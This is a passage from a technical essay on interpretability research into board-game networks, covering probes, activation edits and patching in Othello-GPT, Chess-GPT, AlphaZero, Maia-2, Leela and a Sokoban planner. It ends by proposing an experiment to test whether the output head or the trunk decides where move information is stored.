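Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. These were wrong for at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for a model with random weights. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer were wrong for 1.7% of squares after layer 7, compared with 26.2% for random weights. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

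The labels were the problem. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" for the discs of the player to move and "yours" for the opponent's, and linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy.

The labels matter because a linear probe can only add weighted numbers. Suppose one number in the vector is +1 if the disc on E6 belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and another is +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when the two numbers have the same sign, so its colour depends on their product, which the probe can't compute. Similarly, an additive policy head can't express a preference for particular pairs of squares.

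The next table combines both sets of probes with a logit lens test, in which Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg applied the model's output matrix to every layer:

| After layer | Nonlinear probe: black, white, empty | Linear probe: mine, yours, empty | Top move illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 90.9% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 92.5% | 94.8% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 97.2% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 96.6% | 98.3% | 7.9% |
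| 5 | 97.6% | 99.0% | 4.9% |
| 6 | 98.2% | 99.4% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 98.3% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 95.4% | 99.5% | 0.1% |

The published linear results are numbered from 0. In the table, result 0 is assumed to come after the first layer, because a test applied before any attention could tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time.

An accuracy of 90.9% means almost six wrong squares per board, while 99.6% means about one wrong square every four boards. Legal moves become readable gradually, at the same time as the board.

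Guessing each square's most common content at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, which is a fairer baseline than the linear probe on random weights that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg report. That probe is right for about 35% of squares, while always guessing "empty" is right for about 53%.

Empty squares are the easiest to identify, since a square outside the centre is empty until its name appears in the record. Attention heads in the first layer copy the moves played so far into later vectors. After this step, a probe can tell empty from occupied squares 98.9% of the time. Ownership of a square takes longer to determine because it depends on which discs have changed colour. Probes can also identify which discs the latest move flipped.

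### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this board, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They did this to the last token's vector at every layer from the fourth on. They then compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the model's top predictions. Counting both missing and wrongly included moves, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

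On boards that no legal game can produce, the same test gave an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This is strong evidence that the model computes legal moves from its representation of the board, since these boards can't have appeared in its training data.

The edit is much simpler with the new labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square and got 0.10 errors. When they removed a disc by adding the "empty" direction, they got 0.02 errors. They had to edit several layers for this to work well, possibly because the next layer can restore the original colour after a first edit, as Li and colleagues had seen in one example.

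The board doesn't explain every prediction. From about the 30th move, the model often ranks all legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probes get all 64 squares right. This happens even when the probes only have to be right about the squares that make the moves legal. Late in the game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the board in late positions changes the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The model probably uses more than one method at once.

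### Many local rules

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied how Othello-GPT gets from the board to the legal moves. They found that many neurons (single units of the small networks between attention steps) follow short rules about a few squares. A typical rule is that C0 is empty, D1 holds an opposing disc and E2 holds the player's own disc, which makes C0 a legal move along one diagonal.

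For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position. The questions can concern the contents of a square, the latest move or the discs it flipped. In layer 5 (counting from 0), the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

To test the rules, Singh and colleagues took a line of three squares that makes a certain move legal and switched off the neurons whose rules matched it. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions where this line made the move legal, compared with 7.9% of positions where a different line did.

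The neurons therefore contribute to legality along particular lines, but in about two thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other neurons or mechanisms must also support it. Four questions are also too few for a long line, because every square adds a condition.

These rules are consistent with the evidence for an internal board, because their conditions are facts about the board. But they make it less likely that the model has one general procedure for finding enclosed discs. It seems to have learned many separate checks for particular squares and directions. Layer 5 might then encode a destination as "legal along this diagonal" and "legal along this row", which later steps combine into one score.

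In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared probes with sparse features in their own Othello model. Features in layer 1 most often concerned corners and edges, while those in layers 2 and 4 also concerned central squares, where discs change colour more often. Du and colleagues interpret this as a progression from the board's shape to changes during play. Another possible explanation is that a corner disc can never change colour, so its owner is easier to compute.

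Du and colleagues also looked for features that mark discs the opponent can no longer flip. They found these mainly in layers 2 to 4, but the results varied with the random starting weights. They acknowledge that such features might simply respond to edge and corner patterns.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for board representations in seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision, and similar board features across models. The original result is therefore probably not peculiar to one small transformer. These findings don't show whether the models compute the board by general rules or by many local ones.

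### Pieces in Chess-GPT

Othello models trained on human games gave weaker results. Li and colleagues' championship model predicted an illegal move in 5.17% of positions, and even the best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of squares. Karvonen suspected that the roughly 130,000 training games were too few. He trained Chess-GPT on 16 million human games, and both probes and edits worked on it. This supports his explanation, although he also switched from Othello to chess.

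Each of his probes distinguishes 13 possibilities for one square: six types of piece for each side, or an empty square. Accuracy peaks at 99.1% after layer 6 in the eight-layer model and at 99.6% after layer 12 in the 16-layer model. The larger model spreads the work of computing the board's state over twice as many layers, instead of finishing just as early and using the extra layers to choose a move.

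Since many squares are empty, a probe could reach high overall accuracy while missing the rarer pieces. Karvonen therefore also reports an F1 score for each type. This score combines precision and recall, and is 1 for a perfect probe. Every score is at least 0.97, compared with 0.47 to 0.68 for pieces in models with random weights.

His board edits remove the piece that the model was about to move. The most successful edits change several layers, but he also tried each layer of the smaller model separately:

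| Layer edited | Moves legal on the edited board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Without an edit, 41.0% of the moves are legal on the edited board. Editing the last layer barely changes this figure, presumably because the model has already used the board to work out its move. Editing the first two layers lowers it. Single-layer edits need a stronger push, which in these early layers may damage the computation instead of removing the piece. In the middle layers, the board is readable and can still affect the move.

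Editing a shared vector can change how other squares are represented. When Karvonen edited the vector to remove a pawn on c2, the probe outputs for the other pawns became less certain. In Leela, replacing the vector at one square leaves the other 63 vectors unchanged until the next layer.

These experiments test the current board and the legality of the resulting moves, but not whether Chess-GPT encodes the origin or destination of its next move before writing it. Probes for the players' strength are most accurate at the last layer, while probes for the board are most accurate at an earlier one. Karvonen suggests that the model estimates strength while computing the board and possible moves, and that this estimate affects which move it selects in the final layers.

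### Origin first, then destination

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal and colleagues write each move's starting and ending squares as separate tokens. Researchers can therefore test what the model has learned about moves without training a probe. After the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, they add "f1", the square of a white bishop, and check which square the model predicts next. The legal answers are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6.

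Testing origins requires a small change in training. One version of the model sometimes saw a letter for the piece before a move, such as "N" for a knight. Researchers can then add "N" to an ordinary game record and see which square the model names. The table gives results for this version after training on 200,000 games:

| Prompt and prediction | Legal square | Square used in the game | Random legal guess |
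|---|---|---|---|
| Type of piece, predict its origin | 100.0% | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| Origin, predict the destination | 97.0% | 54.7% | 19.6% |

The 91.8% for origins is only 5.8 points above the 86.0% that random legal guesses would score, because in most positions only one piece of the named type can move. The test mainly shows that the model can locate its pieces, not that it can decide which type of piece to move. The destination result is better evidence of choice, because a piece had about five legal destinations on average.

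The origin square in the destination test also comes from the real game, so moving that piece usually makes some sense. When Toshniwal and colleagues instead gave the model the square of another piece that could move, the share of legal destinations fell from 97.0% to 93.1%. The model was trained on moves people played, and it seems less reliable about legal moves that are pointless.

The model depends on the whole game record to locate pieces. Limiting attention to the last 50 tokens, or 25 single moves, reduced the share of predicted destinations that were legal from 92.9% to 86.0% in a version trained on 50,000 games. In a version trained on 200,000 games, the share fell only from 97.7% to 95.8%. A piece may have reached its present square long before those 50 tokens, so the model has to infer its location from more recent moves.

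Toshniwal and colleagues tested only the model's output. In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar (2024) later studied its 12 layers using the first 20 tokens of 1,000 games. They found four common patterns in about a quarter of the 144 attention heads. In the most frequent pattern, a head draws on the past moves of only one player. Other patterns separate origin squares from destination squares. For example, one head draws on White's earlier destinations when the model is about to predict White's next one.

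A head in layer 3 connects a move's origin and destination most directly. When the model predicts a destination, this head draws almost entirely on the origin just given. When the model predicts an origin, the head draws on both players' earlier destinations. This makes sense because a piece still stands on its last destination unless the opponent has captured it.

Davis and Sukthankar also applied the output matrix to every layer. In one example, the record ends with c1, where a bishop stands, and the model predicts e3. The matrix ranks c1 highest when applied to the input vector, but e3 ranks highest after layer 2. The information about e3 is in the vector of the token "c1". The model has to predict the next token from that vector, so this doesn't show that the information is stored at the origin square.

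Across all the games, the scores after layer 9 closely resemble the final ones, with a median cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 means two lists of scores point in the same direction). The top-ranked move often becomes final only in the last three layers. Davis and Sukthankar conclude that early layers already identify moves that the final layer ranks highly.

This differs from Leela, where early layers rank moves very differently from the complete network. But the two tests aren't equivalent. The language model's test covers only openings, where a few moves are so common that the model may predict them from memory. It also averages over origins and destinations, so it can't show whether one becomes readable before the other. Cosine similarity can also be high because both layers give low scores to the same implausible tokens.

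### Concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's convolutional network keeps a cell for every square, so in principle researchers could look for information about a move at its origin and destination squares. In the best-known study of the network's activations, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked mostly for broader ideas. They trained probes to predict human chess concepts from the activations, and many were accurate, although AlphaZero had learned only from games against itself.

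Many concepts became predictable during training at about the same time that AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. McGrath and colleagues also decomposed the activations and found several interpretable factors. These results show that a network can develop familiar concepts without human examples. But a probe for a concept such as a bishop pair concerns the whole position, so it can't locate the squares of the chosen move.

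A later study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched AlphaZero for concepts that people don't already use. It represented each concept as a direction in the activations and illustrated it with puzzles, which four leading grandmasters then studied. This tested whether people can learn the idea behind a plan, but not whether the network encodes the plan's origins and destinations separately.

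### Threats and skill in Maia-2

Maia-2 stops keeping one vector per square after its convolutional layers. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies a version whose convolutional layers produce eight grids, not the 64 of the version described earlier. The network flattens each grid and converts it into one vector of 1,024 numbers. Two transformer blocks process these eight vectors, and the policy head computes all move scores from their average.

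The researchers studied why Maia-2's play changes with the rating it imitates. They collected 1.15 million positions where the model blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. They then tested whether, at low ratings, it fails to encode the relevant facts or encodes them but doesn't use them well.

Their probes cover 172 yes-or-no concepts. Of these, 128 concern a threat on a particular square, for example whether an opposing piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins, open files and whether a capture is possible on one of eight selected squares. Many of these follow the concepts in the AlphaZero study.

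Jiao and colleagues trained every probe on the average of the eight vectors. Mean accuracy was 96.0% after the first transformer block and 95.9% after the second, compared with 50% for guessing. The average therefore contains information about threats on many squares, even though none of the eight vectors belongs to a square. The second block doesn't make these threats easier for the probes to detect, so the convolutional layers or the first block must have computed most of this information.

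A probe for whether an opposing piece on e5 is under threat can score well above 50% by detecting only whether e5 holds an opposing piece, because many positions without the threat have none there. A stricter test would compare only positions with an opposing piece on e5.

Probe accuracy barely changed with the rating. For a typical concept, its standard deviation across the 11 rating groups was 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. Maia-2 thus seems to encode much the same threats when it imitates a weak player, but to give them less weight in choosing a move.

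To test this, Jiao and colleagues froze the network and retrained only its policy head, separately for each of 71 concepts. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The starting figure is low because they selected positions where the model blunders at the lowest rating. A head trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0% at the low ratings.

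The improvement shows that the low-rating activations contain useful information about the best move, but it probably overstates how much. In the positions for a threat on e5, the best move always responds to that threat, often by capturing on e5. A head trained only on such positions can learn to favour moves to e5 in general, which makes the best move easier to find. This would also explain why, in most rating groups, a head trained for one concept performs worse than the original head on positions for other concepts.

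In a second experiment, the researchers left the policy head unchanged and amplified sparse features associated with the relevant concept. At the low ratings, the share of best moves rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features. This gain was smaller than the first experiment's, but it is more convincing evidence that Maia-2 can already use these concepts, because the policy head was the original one.

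Jiao and colleagues tested facts about the current position, including some possible captures, and the quality of the final move. They didn't test whether the averaged vector encodes the chosen move's origin and destination separately. Positions where two pieces can reach the same destination would be useful for testing this.

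## Whether the output head explains where moves are encoded

The from-to head in Leela and Maia-3 scores a move from the vectors at its origin and destination squares, and information about the chosen move gathers on those squares. The head might cause this, but the trunks of these networks also keep one vector per square throughout, which might keep information in place under any head. Jenner and colleagues started from an idea similar to the head explanation when they guessed that future moves, too, would be represented on their own squares.

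### What the head fixes

Let h_u be the final vector of square u. The from-to formula for a move from s to t implies

∂ logit(s, t) / ∂h_u = 0 for every square u other than s and t

Changing any other final vector therefore doesn't affect the move's score. This holds for every network with such a head, trained or not. It also holds for the vectors right after the last attention step, because the small network and normalisations that remain process each square separately. By then, everything that raises the score of the knight move to g6 must be at g6 or at the knight's square.

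Other squares can still affect the knight move's probability through the scores of competing moves. If another move m has probability p(m), raising its score by a small amount ε lowers the logarithm of the knight move's probability by about ε × p(m).

Competing moves also spread the effect of training. If π(m) is the target probability of a move, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that move's score is p(m) − π(m). The policy head's training signal at a square is then

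∂Loss / ∂h_u = Σ over legal moves m from or to u of (p(m) − π(m)) × ∂ logit(m) / ∂h_u

Suppose the network gives the opening move e2-e4 a probability of 30%, but the target is 50%. The error is −0.2, so training raises this move's score. The errors of the other 19 legal moves add up to +0.2, so training also changes the vectors at squares such as g1 and f3. The 20 legal moves involve 10 origin squares and 16 destination squares, or 26 in total. Because masked illegal moves add nothing, the other 38 squares, including a1, get no signal from the policy head at this layer.

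The restriction does not apply one attention step earlier. Attention computes g6's next vector from every square's vector, each with some positive weight, so a change at a3 can alter g6's next vector and, through it, the knight move's score. The training signal can therefore reach all 64 squares.

The output head's formula does not determine where a network stores information about a move before the last attention step. One network could compute at g6 that the sacrifice on g6 wins and store the result there, while another could store it at a3 and copy it to g6 in the last attention step. If both end with the same final vectors, they play the same moves and have the same loss.

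Training may still favour the first arrangement. Copying uses up attention capacity, because an attention head carries far fewer numbers per square than the square's vector holds. If attention is nearly even at the start of training, g6 draws on a3 with a weight of only about 1/64, while its own earlier vector continues through the residual stream. Most of the training signal that arrives at g6 would then go back to g6 in the layers below. This is an argument about a tendency, not a measurement, and it depends on the trunk as much as on the output head, because the output head sends the signal to the move's squares and the residual stream keeps most of it there.

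### Why the trunk might be enough

Monroe and colleagues argue that giving each square its own token lets the vector specialise in that square instead of representing the whole board. The residual stream makes this easy, because a square's information stays in its token unless a layer overwrites it. Monroe and Chalmers noticed that squares in their largest network rarely attend to themselves, although tokens in language models often do. That would make sense if the residual stream already preserves a square's own information, so that attention can be used to bring in information from other squares.

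Attention also makes the vector at h4 the convenient place to work out what a piece on h4 could do, whatever output head the network uses. If the network stored its assessment of h4 at a3, knight heads would collect information for it from b1, c2, c4 and b5, which are a knight's move from a3 but not from h4.

This explains why facts about a square would stay on that square, but not why facts about other squares should move to the chosen move's origin and destination. With a dense head, the network could keep information about the bishop's support on d3 and the king's weakness on h8, and the head could combine them. So the trunk more naturally explains why facts are stored locally in the middle layers, and the from-to head more naturally explains why they are finally gathered on two squares.

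### What the chess evidence supports

In BT4, the influence on the preferred move becomes more concentrated on that move's start and destination squares in deeper layers. Lin and colleagues note that this is consistent with the policy head. But they studied only one network and didn't vary its head, so they couldn't test whether a different head would have produced a different pattern.

Some of the rise with depth may also be unavoidable. A feature at d3 in layer 2 has many later attention steps in which to affect a move from h3 to h7, while the same feature in layer 13 has only one. Even a network that stored its decision on an unrelated square until late would probably show more concentration on the move's squares near the end. The layer at which information reaches those squares is therefore more informative than the fact that it reaches them.

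In at least one case, information about a later move reaches the square where the output head uses it about as late as possible. Lin and colleagues examined the knight sacrifice on g6 in BT4 and found a group of rook-attack features at h4, where the rook will later give mate. They also found a feature in layer 14's attention that moves information about this follow-up onto g6, and no later step can move anything between squares. Other features may have carried some of the information earlier, and this is a single position, but it suggests that information about the mate can stay on its own square until the output head has to use it on another.

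The patching results for the third move also favour the trunk explanation. The head doesn't use h4 to score the knight's move to g6, yet information at h4 matters for that choice in the middle layers. The head explanation could reasonably account for this, though. Two turns later, the network will have to score the rook move to h4, using the same weights and the vectors at d4 and h4. Training on such positions could teach it to assess rook moves at h4 before it is time to play them. In some puzzles the third move is already legal, so the head can use its destination square directly.

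The from-to policy head explains less well where the network encodes the opponent's moves, because it never scores them. A feature in layer 8 of BT4 marks squares where an opposing rook or queen could give check within two moves, with a precision of 98.3% and a recall of 39.5%. When the turn changes, the input swaps the labels of the two sides, so the rook or queen becomes the player's own piece and this feature no longer describes its threat. Yet the network encodes the threat on the square it concerns. That square may matter for one of the player's own moves, but the policy head doesn't require the network to mark it.

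The stronger effects at destinations than at origins are harder to use as evidence. The head uses both squares, so equal effects might seem the natural prediction. However, the training signal needn't be equal. Suppose the target gives the rook on d4 a total probability of 60%, all of it for d4-h4. The network has the total right but gives d4-h4 only 20% and d4-d8 the other 40%. The errors are −0.4 and +0.4. Writing q for origin vectors and k for destination vectors, and leaving out the constant √d, the signals are:

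| Vector | Training signal |
|---|---|
| Destination vector of h4 | −0.4 × q(d4) |
| Destination vector of d8 | +0.4 × q(d4) |
| Origin vector of d4 | 0.4 × (k(d8) − k(h4)) |

If the two destination vectors are similar, the signal nearly cancels at the origin but not at the destinations. The reverse happens when the network moves the wrong rook to the right square. A piece can usually reach several squares, while many squares can be reached by only one piece, so the network may choose the wrong destination more often than the wrong piece. A from-to head could therefore give the origin and destination unequal roles by itself. But the way the positions were altered may also hide the origin's role, so the asymmetry doesn't favour either explanation by much.

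### A feature for the value of the whole position

The network's estimate of who is winning isn't tied to a particular square, so the trunk explanation doesn't predict where to find it, but the value head might. Lin and colleagues describe the features for very good and very bad positions in layer 14 of BT4 as active on every square, but their measured recall is 41.6% and 77.7% respectively. In such positions, the features are therefore active on an average of about 27 and 50 of the 64 squares, which is still far more than the two squares involved in a move.

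How strongly a value head encourages this depends on how it combines the squares. The value head in Maia-3 averages the 64 final vectors. Each vector contributes 1/64 of the average, so training sends exactly the same signal to all of them:

∂Value / ∂h_u = (1/64) × ∂Value / ∂(average), for every square u

The average of a number over the board's 64 squares rises by 1 if the number rises by 64 at one square or by 1 at every square. Since normalisation limits the size of each vector, spreading the increase is easier.

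The older Leela network and the network of Monroe and Chalmers instead flatten the board. They reduce each square's vector to 32 numbers with one shared formula, join the results into a list of 2,048 numbers, and give every entry its own weights in the next step. This kind of head can use all the squares, but it could also learn to take the estimate from a1 alone.

If BT4 has a flattening value head like these related networks, the value feature can be spread across squares but doesn't have to be. The trunk may also help spread it. The small network in layer 14 uses the same weights on every square, so if many vectors contain similar signs that the position is won, it will add the same feature to all of them. The value feature therefore fits the idea that the last layer puts information where the heads can use it, but it is weaker evidence than a move feature that a from-to head needs on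 one particular square. It also shows that a vector in this trunk can contain facts about more than its own square.

### Plans on the board in Sokoban

Sokoban provides a comparison because the network's output at each step is the direction to move the player, not a square. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

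In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent convolutional network that keeps 32 numbers per square in each of its three layers and runs through the layers three times before every step. For every square of the 8 × 8 board, they asked in which direction the next box will leave the square, if one ever does, and from which direction the player will next enter it.

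Linear probes were trained to answer these questions, some from the square's own 32 numbers and others from the numbers for the 3 × 3 block around it. The larger probes were barely better. With the raw input, the larger block helped a lot, so neighbouring squares do contain useful information. The trained network has apparently already brought that information into the square's own numbers.

Bush and colleagues then changed the plan inside the network. They built levels with a short and a long solution, added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route, and added a movement direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. The table compares it with adding random directions of similar size:

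| Layer changed | Player's route: probe directions | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across attempts, so the comparison for boxes in layer 1 is weak. In layer 3 the difference is large for both kinds of route. The plan can therefore be read at individual squares, and changing it there changes what the network does.

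Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found an even simpler representation in a separately trained network of the same design. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and classified 59 as part of the plan. A typical plan channel represents one direction, such as right, and a high number at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. AlphaZero's policy planes describe chess moves the same way, but this network has no such output.

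To check the classification, the researchers erased what selected channels had kept from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 plan channels reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels alone doesn't explain the difference.

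The network can also keep two plans for one square. If two boxes will cross it in different directions, a channel for the near future holds the first push and another channel holds the second. Once the first box has passed, the second push moves into the near-future channel.

The format changes at the end of the computation, where some channels select the next action and represent it at the player's square. Four others then spread it over all squares, and a fully connected network uses these four to choose the action. Such a network would normally receive the grid as one flattened list, with weights for every cell. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed the four spread-out channels, they could make the player take a different action in 99.7% of tests. Changing the box channels succeeded in 86.3%.

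The network stores its plan on individual squares but spreads the answer it passes to the head across the whole board. This is good evidence that a trunk can keep future moves on individual squares without a from-to head, and that the final steps can adapt to a different kind of head. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same planning mechanisms in four more networks with different starting weights.

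It is less clear how far this carries over to chess. Boxes in Sokoban move one square at a time, and the network's convolutions mainly combine neighbouring squares, so a plan can grow from each square to the next. In chess, a rook can cross the board in one move, and a transformer's attention can carry information just as far. The transformer's trunk could therefore more easily store a plan elsewhere, even if doing so has little benefit.

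### Training one trunk with different heads

Braun trained different heads on the same trunk and compared how well the networks predicted moves. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary the head in the same way and compare what the middle layers encode. A small chess transformer would be enough to start with. Monroe and Chalmers's 6-million-parameter network has eight layers and 256 numbers per square, and it was trained on a single A100 graphics processor. It solved 65.3% of a set of chess puzzles, so it should solve enough positions for tests of tactics.

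The most useful change would be a shuffled from-to head. A fixed random table gives every square a stand-in elsewhere on the board, for example b7 for e2 and g1 for e4. The head then computes the score of e2-e4 from the final vectors of b7 and g1. The input still puts the pawn at e2, and attention still has to follow the real geometry of the board. Two more heads would help interpret the result:

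| Head | Where the last layer must put the information | Middle layers if the head decides | Middle layers if the trunk decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| From-to | The move's two squares | The move's two squares | The move's two squares |
| Shuffled from-to | The two stand-ins | The two stand-ins | The move's two squares |
| Origin planes | The origin | Mostly the origin | Both squares |
| Average of all squares, then a list of moves | Anywhere | No preference for the move's squares | The move's two squares |

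The explanations predict the same result for the ordinary from-to head but different results for the shuffled head, so only the shuffled head can separate them. The trunk can also produce what the shuffled head needs. If all other scores are equal, an attention bias of about 7 is enough for a stand-in to place 95% of its attention on the square it replaces. One attention head can copy only part of that square's vector, but several together can copy more.

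The networks should have the same trunk, games and number of training steps, with several sets of starting weights for each head. The value head should average all squares so that it doesn't favour particular ones. Monroe and Chalmers train an extra policy output on a smoothed version of the move probabilities. Researchers would have to remove this output or shuffle it in the same way. Otherwise, it would keep sending a training signal to the move's real squares.

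After the networks are trained, linear probes would test whether each layer encodes the origin and destination of the network's own preferred move. For the shuffled network, one set of probes would score each square from its own vector and another from its stand-in's vector. The test positions should include many in which two pieces can reach the same destination and each has other good moves. The baselines would be a network with random weights and guesses based only on the legal moves.

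Patching would then test whether the network uses what the probes find. Some pairs of positions should differ in which piece moves to a fixed destination, and others in where a fixed piece goes, so that the origin and the destination have an equal chance to show an effect. For each layer, researchers would compare patches at the real squares, at the stand-ins and at the most influential other square. The networks compared should have similar accuracy, because a network that has failed to learn the shuffle may encode its moves badly.

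If patches at the stand-ins have the larger effect from the middle layers on, the head has shaped the representation many layers before the output. If patches at the real squares have the larger effect until the last attention steps, the trunk explains most of the pattern and the head explains only the final part. A gradual shift from the real squares to the stand-ins would show how many layers the head affects. The Sokoban results and the late transfer to g6 in BT4 make it more likely that the real squares matter more in most layers, though neither result comes from a chess transformer with a different head.

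The same networks could also settle the dispute about the third move. If the trunk learns where to encode future moves because the head is trained on present ones, information about the rook's later arrival on h4 should appear at h4's stand-in, the square whose vector the shuffled head uses to score moves to h4. If the geometry of the board keeps that information local, it should remain at h4.
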